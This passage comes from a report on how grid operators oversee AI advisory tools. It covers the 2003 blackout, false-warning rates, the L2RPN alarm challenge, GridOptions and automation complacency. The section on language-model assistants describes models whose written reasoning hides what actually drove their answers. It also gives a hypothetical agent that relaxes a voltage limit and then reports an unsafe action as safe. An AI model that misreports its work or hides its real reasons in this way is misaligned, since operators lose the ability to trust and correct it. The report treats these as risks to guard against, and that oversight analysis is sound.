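| 15:08 | Support staff restart the main server; the alarm software stays frozen | Support staff believe they have fixed the problem |
| 15:19 | | AEP calls again; an operator replies that there are no alarms and so no problem |
| 15:32:03 | The Hanna–Juniper line disconnects | No alarm; from 15:35, several callers report disturbances |
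| 15:41:35 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects for good | At 15:42 an operator tells support staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the blackout spreads | |

The first three lines to disconnect for good were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. They failed because they touched trees that had grown too tall, so a simple check for overloaded lines would not have predicted the failures. Each failure shifted more power onto the remaining lines.

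For almost an hour and a half, operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that the grid was sound, and so dismissed correct information from outside. Even after 15:35, when power plants and another control centre reported disturbances, they thought the fault was on somebody else's system. Some charts on the control room wall had also frozen, their pens drawing a flat line at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone reported the problem.

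The clues also reached different people. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the transmission operator, each kept a handwritten log, and they rarely shared what callers had told them. At 15:42 one of them told the support staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." The task force found no sign that he told the other operators then.

MISO, which monitored the wider region, had a physics-based check, called a state estimator, that might have exposed the danger. At about 12:15 the estimator gave a poor result because its model showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected this by 13:00 but forgot to switch the automatic five-minute runs back on, and went to lunch. When MISO restored them at about 14:40, the estimator failed again because another line had disconnected and the model still showed it as in service, which an operator mistakenly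 confirmed. The estimator did not produce a valid result until 15:41, and it returned to normal automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout, although it thought 15:46 might already have been too late. Operators had the authority to cut demand, but for most of the afternoon they didn't know they needed to.

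NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act, and rejects the explanation that "the alarm processor failed". The timeline supports this. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, and the support staff received at least three automatic pages that afternoon, the first at about 14:20, when remote terminals failed. After the restart at 15:08, the staff relied on diagnostics that showed every program running and did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

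A company can detect a silent failure with a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to a separate device. If the signal stops, the device sounds an alarm. But a stalled program may still send its heartbeat, so a better test is to send an artificial fault through the whole alarm system and confirm that an alarm appears on the operator's screen. AI advisory systems need the same checks, because an operator who sees no recommendation must be able to tell whether the AI had nothing to recommend or had stopped working.

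### Alarm load

FirstEnergy's operators had too few alarms, but too many can also hide an error. On the same afternoon, MISO's system registered alarms for breakers that had opened in FirstEnergy's area, but MISO's operators missed them. Each alarm named a breaker, so operators had to look up which line it belonged to.

Alarm load is the number of alarms one operator must handle in a given time. The two best-known references, both from process industries such as refining and chemicals, are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Their usual benchmark for normal operation is an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator, or 144 a day. An operator can manage at most about two every ten minutes over a long period, and more than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. ISA-18.2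 also allows alarms only for conditions that require a response from the operator.

These limits are based on the number of alarms and only loosely reflect how long each one takes to resolve. An operator can acknowledge a familiar equipment alarm in seconds, but a warning that the AI may be wrong can require a separate study. An AI warning system can therefore stay far below 144 alarms a day and still take up too much of the operator's time.

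### Why most warnings are false

Suppose an advisory system gives a recommendation every five minutes, or 288 a day, and 1 in 1,000 is wrong. A warning system catches 95% of the wrong ones, but also fires on 2% of the correct ones. The probability that a recommendation is wrong once the warning has fired is

P = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of wrong recommendations (0.001), c the share of them that the warning catches (0.95), and f the share of correct ones on which it fires falsely (0.02). The result is about 0.045. Over 1,000 days, the numbers are as follows.

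| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | 274 | 14 | 288 |
| Correct recommendation | 5,754 | 281,958 | 287,712 |
| Total | 6,028 | 281,972 | 288,000 |

The operator gets about six warnings a day, and only one in 22 points to a real error. The warning system is accurate by most standards, but the AI is right so often that false warnings about just 2% of its correct recommendations far outnumber its errors.

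If each warning takes fifteen minutes to check, operators spend an hour and a half a day on warnings, almost all of it checking recommendations that were fine. Operators who dismiss every warning without checking will be right more than 95% of the time and will learn from daily experience that dismissing warnings works, even though they let through all 274 errors that the system flagged.

Operators have good reason to accept recommendations that come without a warning, since only about 1 in 20,000 of them is wrong. That reliability encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, and about every 70 days an error arrives without a warning. The error rate also stays this low only while the warning system works. If the system fails silently, as FirstEnergy's alarms did, operators see no warning whether a recommendation is right or wrong.

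For half of the warnings to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. Engineers can usually lower it by raising the warning threshold, but the system then catches fewer errors. They can also require two checks to agree before the system issues a warning. If both checks have the rates in the example and their mistakes are independent, about 69% of joint warnings are real, and these warnings still catch 90% of the errors. But independence is hard to achieve, because two checks that use the same faulty database tend to fail together.

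The odds that a warning is real also change with conditions. If a storm raises the share of wrong recommendations from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, nearly half of the warnings are real, even though the warning system is no better. An operator who learned on quiet days to ignore the warnings will probably ignore them during the storm too.

### An AI that has to ration its warnings

In 2021 a competition tested whether an AI could warn of its own failure without wasting the operator's attention. It was part of "Learning to Run a Power Network", a series of challenges in which teams build AI agents, programs that choose actions on their own, to run a simulated grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a retrospective on the earlier rounds, proposed that the next step be trustworthy interaction between people and machines, with the goal of building assistants for operators instead of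 fully autonomous systems.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the new round, which attracted 100 participants. Each agent ran part of a standard test grid through 24 simulated weeks in five-minute steps. An automated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. A run ended in failure if any customers lost power.

Agents could raise an alarm when they were likely to fail, and had to name which of three areas the trouble would start in. Each alarm used one point of an attention budget that held at most three points and regained 1.5 a day. At six warnings a day, the warning system in the example above would use up a full budget in about sixteen hours.

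An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, with the highest score at 35 minutes. The organisers reasoned that an operator could not complete a study in the last ten minutes, and that a warning more than an hour ahead was not selective enough. Naming the wrong area cut the score by a third, and a failure without a valid alarm lost the agent 200 points. A run without failure scored the full 100, so agents had no incentive to fail on purpose after a well-timed alarm.

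The winning agent searched for sequences of up to four actions, simulated the best ones, and raised an alarm only if none of them would relieve an overload. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the second-placed team combined fixed rules with a neural network. The network estimated how appropriate an alarm was at a given moment.

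Each agent kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks and failed in the other eight. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its failures, and the runner-up before four. In the winner's other three failures, the alarm came only ten minutes ahead, too late to count. The runner-up was too late three times and too early once, when it warned 75 minutes ahead and then ran out of budget. In two failures, both agents' alarms were well timed partly by luck, because they would probably have sent another if they had had budget left. Both agents also often named the wrong area. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents could not yet be considered trustworthy enough.

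No human operator responded to these alarms, because the budget represented a person's attention. The results therefore show how often the agents predicted their failures, but not whether an operator could have prevented them.

The researchers then tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. They paired it with two agents over 24 simulated months, and both agents failed in every month. The rule gave a valid alarm in 14 cases with an agent that never acted and in 10 with an agent that took corrective action. After the researchers added a simulation of possible line losses, those numbers rose to 21 and 13.

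The passive agent failed for obvious reasons. The active agent solved many of those problems, so the rule used up its budget on alarms about overloads that were about to disappear. The active agent's remaining failures had more complicated causes, which the rule often missed. Improving an AI can therefore make its errors harder to detect, so a company that updates its model has to retest the warning system. Marot and colleagues suggested that a learned alarm might do better than fixed rules. That alarm would be another model trained on past cases, so it could also be confidently wrong in a rare situation.

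## What operators need to understand about the model

When a warning casts doubt on an AI recommendation, the operator has to decide whether to follow, check or reject the recommendation. Operators need to know what the AI is for, which data it uses and where it tends to fail, so they can predict when it will be unreliable and know what to do then. Companies often call this "technical understanding" without saying what it includes.

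Some people in the industry say they lack this knowledge. In a 2024 survey by NERC, 41% of respondents found AI tools hard to understand, 47% disagreed that they would know when one gave a bad answer, and 28% did not know what they would have to do if it failed. The survey is weak evidence of how common these problems are, because only 47 people answered and they chose to take part. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the 47% figure. The 28% should be the easiest to help, because a written procedure and a drill can teach people what to do when a tool fails, whereas recognising a bad answer takes more knowledge of the tool.

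### Who needs to know what

An operator needs to know six things about a model. The first is its purpose, because a forecast built for planning maintenance a week ahead may be too coarse for deciding whether to start a power plant now. The second is its inputs, including how old they are and what is missing. In the example of the damaged fitting on line C, it would have helped the operator to know that the AI takes line limits from a database and receives no reports from repair crews.

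The operator also needs to know the software's objective, which is what it is set to maximise or minimise. A tool that minimises cost tends to run lines closer to their limits than one that minimises overloads. The operator needs to know the operating envelope as well, to recognise when to stop relying on the model at all.

Fifth, operators need to know the model's known failures. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a paper on AI for relieving overloaded lines, points out that models trained on data can react to input changes too small for a person to notice. Operators can still learn to be suspicious when a recommendation reverses while the grid has hardly changed. Finally, they need to know what changed in the latest version, since experience with the old model may not apply to a retrained one.

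CIGRE, an international association of power-grid engineers, says everyone involved with these technologies must understand their maturity, requirements and risks. This is a reasonable general aim, but a company still has to decide who learns the details. The table shows one way to divide them. The model owner is the manager responsible for the model's use.

| Role | Needs to know | Availability |
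|---|---|---|
| Operator | Purpose, inputs, objective, operating envelope, known failures, recent changes | On shift |
| Support engineer | Data connections, logs, how to restart the model or restore an earlier version | By phone at any hour |
| Model owner | Training data, test results, past errors, reasons for the limits of the envelope | Office hours, unless the operator needs the owner's permission to halt the AI |
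| Vendor | Code, design, faults at other customers | At any hour, if only the vendor can repair a fault that cannot wait |

Who must be reachable at night depends on the fallback. If operators may halt the AI on their own authority and can do its task by hand until morning, they need only a support engineer to confirm that the AI has stopped and that nothing else depends on it. If the fallback lasts only two hours, someone who can repair the model must answer within that time. NLR's slides on generative AI for the grid include deference to people with specialised knowledge among the principles for grid operations. Operators can follow this principle at night only if their company pays a specialist to be on call.

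### How GridOptions finds its recommendations

GridOptions, the tool that recommends switching actions at the Dutch grid company TenneT, is one of the first AI-based advisory systems in a real grid control room. It addresses congestion, which occurs when more power would flow through a line than it can carry. Congestion has forced TenneT to postpone maintenance and refuse some new connections, and relieving it by paying power plants to change their output is expensive.

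Switching is a cheaper remedy. Many substations have two busbars (heavy conductors that lines and transformers connect to) joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two electrically separate points, so power takes different routes through the surrounding grid. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool, which covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where developers want to connect many solar parks. At most three couplers may be open at once.

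Even nine substations allow too many combinations for a person to examine. If each could be split in 20 ways (an invented figure), the number of possible layouts with up to three open couplers would be

1 + 9·20 + 36·20² + 84·20³ = 686,581

There are 36 ways to choose two of the nine substations and 84 ways to choose three. The tool also has to account for how flows change over the day and what happens if any one line or transformer fails.

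The inputs are TenneT's own grid model and its forecasts of generation and consumption for the next day. The software then works in five steps:

1. It calculates the flows for every layout and time step, both with all equipment in service and after each single loss, using a fast approximation.
2. It keeps layouts that stay within the limits, giving priority to those that do so for many hours in a row.
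3. It combines these layouts into strategies. A strategy specifies the layout for every time step of the day.
4. It groups similar strategies and selects about 20 to 30 that differ from each other.
5. It recalculates the selected strategies in full, with the same commercial simulator that TenneT uses in daily operations.

In the third step, each strategy gets a cost, and the software looks for the cheapest. In simplified form the cost is

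C = Σ_t (w₁·L_t + w₂·M_t + w₃·s_t + w₄·o_t + w₅·d_t)

For each time step t, L_t is the highest line loading with everything in service, and M_t is the highest after the worst single loss. s_t is 1 if the layout changes at that step and 0 otherwise, o_t is the number of open couplers, and d_t is the amount of switching. The weights w₁ to w₅ set how much each of these matters.

Suppose that opening two couplers for four hours lowers M_t from 98% to 85%. This uses eight coupler-hours and improves M_t by 13 percentage points in each hour, or 52 in total. Ignoring the other terms, the software opens the couplers only if one coupler-hour is weighted at less than 6.5 percentage points. The right weight cannot be calculated, because it depends on how much an operator dislikes a complicated layout. The software therefore draws many sets of weights at random and finds good strategies for each, so that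 operators can make the trade-off themselves.

The fifth step is necessary because the fast approximation leaves out reactive power, which also heats a line. For example, a line with a limit of 100 megavolt-amperes might carry 95 megawatts of real power and 40 megavars of reactive power. The approximation would put it at 95% of its limit, but its true loading would be √(95² + 40²) ≈ 103 megavolt-amperes, an overload.

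None of these five steps uses a trained neural network. GridOptions counts as AI in the broader sense of automated search, and Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a way to make later versions faster. The tool is therefore easier to explain than most of the models in this report, and findings about it may not carry over to them.

### What TenneT's operators see

Operators work with a table that shows, for each strategy and hour, the highest loading before and after the loss of one grid element, how many substations have to change, and how many couplers are open. Yellow and red cells mark loadings above warning thresholds. The default strategy keeps all couplers closed, and operators prefer it when it is feasible. Operators can also view a list of individual lines, or a drawing of each substation that uses the same symbols as their energy management system.

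The developers first considered generating new strategies every day. That took too long to compute, and Viebahn and colleagues also expected it to overload the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it. TenneT instead chose a shortlist that engineers revise about once a month, after analysing many past days and discussing new strategies with the operators. Every day the software recalculates the flows for the strategies on the list.

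The shortlist fits Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, in which experienced people recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and mentally test the action that worked then, instead of comparing many options. An operator who has used a strategy twenty times knows how it behaves. However, the best strategy for an unusual day may not be on the list. Simple strategies can still lower the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, according to Viebahn and colleagues, who planned a more detailed analysis for a separate article.

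For the first version of GridOptions, the six things an operator needs to know fit into a short table.

| Item | GridOptions, first version |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent overloads expected the next day by reconfiguring substations |
| Inputs | Grid model and forecasts of generation and consumption |
| Objective | Low loading, few changes, simple layouts |
| Operating envelope | Nine substations, at most three open couplers, planning the evening before |
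| Known failures | Forecasts can be wrong; the search does not optimise voltage or the grid's stability after a fault |
| Recent changes | The latest revision of the shortlist |

The row on known failures could matter most, because a strategy can be marked green in every cell and still be a poor choice on a day when voltage is the problem, as it was in Spain.

### What studies with operators found

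In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. Nobody failed a task, and the average score was 90 out of 100. The average score on a trust questionnaire was 69. The operators had little experience with AI tools and differed in how much transparency they wanted.

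The researchers then recorded three of the eight using the tool freely. Two had done especially well in the first round, and one had done less well. All three followed almost the same 20 steps, from choosing the data to inspecting the exact switching actions. They rated usability at 92 and workload at 0, the lowest possible score.

These results show that the operators could use the tool, but not that they could oversee it. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that none of the situations included a poor solution from the AI, so the operators had no chance to catch one. Three ratings are also too few to establish that the workload is low, especially when they come from calm test sessions run by the company that built the tool.

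In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, in which they open the substation drawing and check the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. Skipping these steps saves time and may reflect expertise, but an operator who doesn't open the drawing would miss any change an engineer had made to the strategy in the monthly revision. Researchers could test this by altering one switch in a familiar strategy and counting how many operators notice.

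*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) sets out the framework for AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic whose partners include TenneT and the French grid company RTE. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues argue that people need four mental models: of the system they control, of the AI's abilities and limits, of their own strengths and weaknesses, and of how their decisions affect those of colleagues. Training on an AI tool usually covers only the AI's abilities and limits.

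The framework also lists four ways an interface can build this knowledge. Transparency means explaining the AI's output. Exploration lets people try things out, for example by changing an input to see how the recommendation changes. Animation, in the framework's sense, requires people to contribute, perhaps by writing down their own solution before seeing the AI's. Mirroring shows people patterns in their own behaviour, such as a habit of accepting every recommendation late in a shift.

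GridOptions offers little of the last three, because information flows only from the tool to the operator. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a version in which information flows both ways. They held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators thought aloud as they made decisions. These showed that decisions depend strongly on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. Operators have time to explore a day ahead, when forecasts diverge, but must act quickly in real time, when the problem is clear.

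In the researchers' design for real-time use, an operator facing an unexpected outage first checks the existing plans, then asks the AI for new options in one region, to be calculated within five minutes. With more time, the operator can fix the layout of one substation, let the AI optimise the rest and repeat. An operator who does this often would learn how much each constraint affects the result. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis based on observation at TenneT, adds that operators already compare information across many separate tools, so another screen could make the work harder. The researchers have yet to show that these designs help operators find errors.

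Larger tests may follow. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which summarizes the project's progress up to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and methods for measuring workload and trust, but gives no results from grid operators.

### Explaining a recommendation or checking it

An operator who doubts a recommendation can ask why the AI made it or work out what would happen if it were carried out. These two approaches produce different kinds of evidence.

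Explanations of a model's reasoning often take the form of contributions from each input. For a simple linear forecast, the contribution of input i is

c_i = b_i · (x_i − m_i)

where x_i is today's value, m_i the average value and b_i the weight that the model gives to that input. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 megawatts more demand than on an average day, and the explanation attributes 900 of them to a temperature of 38 degrees. An operator who can see frost outside knows at once that the thermometer is wrong. For a neural network the weights are not fixed in this way, so software has to estimate the contributions, and the estimate can itself mislead.

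An explanation can only cover what the model takes into account. In the line C example, the model recommended opening line L because that would relieve line B by 60 megawatts. An explanation giving that reason would have been correct, but the operator would not have learned about the damaged fitting from it.

Operators can check a proposed action by simulating it, as in the physics-based check in the previous section, without knowing why the AI proposed it. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes grid engineers as already working this way, exploring solutions by hand and verifying them by simulation, with few automated assistants. A simulation shows whether an action keeps the grid within its limits, but not whether a better action exists or whether the AI was pursuing the right objective.

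Checking also takes time. Mussi and colleagues define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect at 18:30 and switching takes ten minutes, the operator has to decide by 18:20. If running a simulation and reviewing its results takes eight minutes, the check has to begin by 18:12. If a recommendation arrives at 18:15, the operator can only accept it unchecked, reject it or use a fallback prepared earlier.

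NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found in a review that tools for optimising switching still run full calculations too slowly for use within the day, though the fast approximation is good enough for optimising line loading. It also judged the interfaces of existing tools too basic for control rooms. A company may be able to run a full calculation to check one recommendation, as an operator would, long before it can do so for thousands of alternatives.

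For switching and redispatch, simulation is a better check than an explanation whenever there is time to run it. Explanations matter more for forecasts, which operators cannot check against physics. They also help model owners, who have weeks to investigate why a model relies on a strange input.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software, hosts a project that grew out of AI4REALNET. According to the project's description, explanation techniques and uncertainty estimates will make recommendations "transparent and auditable". Experiments in other fields have given mixed results on whether such information helps people catch more errors.

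In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload was the cause. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging reviews and answering law-school admission test questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

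Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found a more favourable result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes erred. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. The benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to follow.

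The maze result suggests that a useful explanation in a control room would be one that operators can check quickly. They could quickly check a display that shows the predicted flow on each line next to its limit, with the date someone last confirmed that limit, but not a ranking of the 40 inputs that most influenced a neural network. However, the studies tested people on apartment prices and mazes rather than a power grid, and trained operators might do better or worse than these volunteers.

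A company that tests a model's explanations on its own operators should count missed errors separately, because overall accuracy can hide them. Suppose operators review 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Without explanations, they accept 90% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 98% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rises from 86% to about 91%, but the number of wrong recommendations they accept also rises, from 50 to 70.

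| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 810 of 900 | 882 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Right decisions in total | 860 | 912 |

The invented explanations raise the share of right decisions from 86% to 91%, and operators would probably report more confidence. But operators also approve 70 wrong actions instead of 50. On a grid, one wrong switching action can do far more harm than rejecting several good ones, so the gain in right decisions may not justify the additional wrong actions.

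GridOptions instead presents evidence for and against several options, which its developers expect to reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection. This is plausible because a person who has to choose among options cannot simply click "accept", but it will remain untested until a study includes bad options.

### Language-model assistants

Language models are attractive as assistants because they produce explanations easily. NREL (now NLR) proposed eGridGPT for control rooms. It combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid for testing actions before anyone carries them out, and leaves the decision to the operator.

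A language model will give a fluent explanation of why it recommends opening a line, but it generates that explanation like any other text, by predicting likely words. Nothing guarantees that the stated reasons determined the recommendation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to test questions and examining the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, but an operator cannot tell from the text alone whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

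In a control room, an assistant might recommend a switching action because it resembles one in an old procedure, then justify it with today's line loadings. If the loadings happen to support the action, the operator can't tell that they weren't the reason for it. The digital twin therefore matters more to the assistant's safety than its explanations do. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes the same idea as a central design principle for AI agents in power systems. GridMind and X-GridAgent, for instance, turn requests in ordinary language into calls to established calculation programs. The review adds that operators need to understand the assumptions and computational path behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation.

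However, a program can correctly solve the wrong problem. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) warns that a study may be invalid even if the software completed every step, for example because it ignored a warning from the solver, the program that calculates the power flows. Suppose an agent requests a flow calculation and the solver finds no solution, which can mean that the grid could not survive the situation. The agent then relaxes a voltage limit, reruns the calculation and reports that the action is safe, but the new result describes a grid with different limits. The paper concludes that agents should not set safety boundaries or make operating decisions on their own.

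An operator can detect this only from a record that ordinary software writes, independently of the language model. The record should show the time of the grid data, the limits, every call to the solver and every warning. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), which presents a first prototype of such an agent for grid companies, includes traceability and role-based access among the industrial requirements. An operator has no time to read a full log during an emergency, so the screen should at least show any limit that differs from the approved one and any solver warning.

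According to OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, the California grid company CAISO already uses several cooperating AI agents every day to manage equipment outages. OATI sells software to grid companies, and the article summarises a panel discussion, so the article is weak evidence of how well the agents work. The panel's list of desirable traits included traceable answers and final authority for operators.

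### Certification, training and vendor secrecy

In North America, the operators who make real-time decisions for the high-voltage grid need a certificate from NERC. It shows that they know how to run a grid, but not that they understand the particular AI tools in their control room, which differ between companies and can change several times while a certificate is valid. Employers are responsible for that training. The EU's formal requirements go further. Article 26 of its AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

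For *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) interviewed control-room experts in Sweden's power industry and surveyed operators. She concluded that operators must keep their knowledge of the equipment and also understand how automated systems behave, especially when several interact. If generation suddenly drops, an operator has to work out whether a technical fault, the weather or something else caused it, and more automation can make the cause harder to see. Operators broadly wanted more automation, but earlier experience with new tools had left them unsure whether the next ones would work. Svensson recommends recurrent training, partly to prevent a loss of manual skill. Her study collected expectations and opinions and did not measure how operators performed.

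Operators learn little about an AI's errors from daily work if the AI is usually right. In the earlier example of a tool with a warning system, a wrong recommendation appeared without a warning about every 70 days. If five operators share the desk around the clock, each sees such an error about once a year and may never find out that the recommendation was wrong. A training simulator, which copies the control-room screens and runs them on a simulated grid, can show an operator ten of these errors in a day.

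For the line C case, instructors could lower the line's limit in the simulated grid, leave the old limit in the AI's data and tell the operator about the damaged fitting by telephone. They could repeat the exercise with a wrong forecast, a frozen recommendation and a model that an engineer updated overnight. The same session should also include correct recommendations, or operators will learn to reject everything. Afterwards, the instructor can ask what the operator expected the AI to do and why. An operator who caught the error by luck needs more practice.

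Vendors may refuse to supply material for training operators, and they have legitimate reasons to protect their code and training data from competitors. Security is another argument for secrecy. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* notes that attacks on a grid's AI are less effective when attackers know little about the network's layout. This justifies keeping information inside the company, but not withholding it from the operators who work there.

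A vendor can tell operators most of what they need to know without disclosing code or revealing how the model works. This includes the model's operating envelope, its inputs, its known failures and the changes in each version. The model owner needs more, including test results broken down by condition, because a model with 99% average accuracy may still perform poorly in ice storms. If the vendor will not share the training data, the grid company can at least run the model on data from its own past storms and outages and record where it fails.

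Open-source software lets a grid company inspect the code, but operators and developers still have to work together so that operators understand the model. GridOptions consists largely of open-source components, apart from the commercial simulator, and its developers still had to involve operators throughout the design and discuss new strategies with them. With a closed product, the grid company has to secure the same information in the contract before it buys. The contract should require notice before every update, a test copy for the training simulator, access to logs and a telephone line staffed at night. Without notice, a remote update could make the operators' knowledge of the model's failures out of date by their next shift.

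## Why attention and skill decline when automation works well

An operator who knows a model's inputs, operating envelope and past failures can still approve a wrong recommendation without checking it. People check less when checking rarely finds anything, and they lose skills they don't use. Both problems can get worse as the AI improves, because a better AI leaves the operator fewer errors to find and less work to do by hand.

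Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in process plants long before machine learning reached control rooms. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These usually include noticing that the automation has failed and taking over from it, which is harder than the routine work it replaced. NERC's 2024 white paper describes a similar shift in grid control rooms, where operators go from verifying the AI's recommendations to approving them without checking.

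### How checking turns into approving

An operator using a new AI system that recommends switching actions might run a separate power-flow study for every recommendation in the first month. If every study agrees with the AI, the operator may begin to skip the study when a recommendation looks familiar. Psychologists call this complacency, which means checking less than the risk warrants because the automation has worked well so far.

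Because nothing goes wrong, the operator looks at fewer figures each week, and approving recommendations becomes a habit. This leads to automation bias, where the operator sees a number on the screen that contradicts the AI's recommendation and assumes there is a good reason for the discrepancy.

The studies also kept the operator informed about which lines were heavily loaded and why. Without them, even a diligent operator understands the grid less well and finds it harder to recognise a wrong recommendation. After a year without working out a switching plan, the operator is also slower at it and has one more reason to accept the AI's plan.

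This can lead operators to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the automation gave no alert (an error of omission). The second happened at FirstEnergy in 2003.

When reviewers check less carefully, more errors can get through. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI gives 100 recommendations a day and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, which makes about 36 errors a year. The number of errors that get through each year is N·e·(1 − c), where N is the number of recommendations a year, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

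| AI's error rate | Errors a year | Reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 73 | 90% | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 90% | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 30% | 26 |

A more accurate AI can let more errors through if its operator pays less attention. Suppose an upgrade halves the AI's error rate from 1 in 500 decisions to 1 in 1,000, but the operator relaxes and catches 30% of the errors instead of 90%. The number of errors that get through then rises from 2 to 7 per 10,000 decisions. The upgrade reduces that number only if the operator still catches more than 80% of the errors.

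The company may take a long time to notice that a reviewer has become careless. There are about three errors a month, and a careful reviewer misses about one every three months, while a careless one misses about two a month. Many of the missed errors will do no visible harm, because the grid usually has some margin.

Careful checking can look like a poor use of an operator's time. If each check takes three minutes and, on average, one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the operator has to do 50 hours of checking for every error there is to find. A busy operator can reasonably conclude that answering a ringing phone matters more.

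### Why demanding more vigilance backfires

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. In the example above, an error appears only once every ten days. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults and that automatic alarms have to do it, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail.

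Companies have long tried to hold operators' attention by making them write readings in a log. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A checkbox marked "I have verified this recommendation" probably has the same weakness, since ticking it takes less thought than copying a number.

Simple repeated actions are tiring as well. Slides from a webinar published by NASPI (2021), a North American group that works on high-speed grid measurements, ask readers to imagine pressing a red button about every two minutes for 90 minutes. The slides claim that fatigue guarantees mistakes within these roughly 45 presses, even though the task is easy, but they give no data. They also warn that operators who trust a tool too little may reject it without good reason.

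In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistakes they expected from the AI. Some also focused on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors. The workshops recorded people's experiences over two short sessions, and grading exams carries none of the time pressure of a failing grid. Still, control room operators who are asked to fully review every recommendation may become frustrated in the same way.

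NERC's white paper warns that demanding constant vigilance backfires and shifts the blame to the operator. An instruction to "verify everything" gives operators no extra time and doesn't make errors more frequent or easier to see, but it means they can be blamed for breaking a rule after an accident.

Even a vigilant operator can face what Bainbridge called an impossible task. If a company installs a computer because it can process more factors than a person, and faster, the operator cannot check in real time that each decision follows the computer's rules. The operator can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable. On a grid, a simulation can support that judgement if there is time to run it.

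### Losing the picture and losing the skill

A person who is out of the loop no longer follows the process well enough to take it over. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. This helped them form predictions and plans, which are more useful in a crisis than a list of current readings. If an AI fails ten minutes before a line overloads, the operator has to decide what to do without that preparation.

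In one experiment, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, an older kind of AI based on explicit rules. After the system failed, they took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with poorer awareness of the situation. How much control they had kept while the system was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

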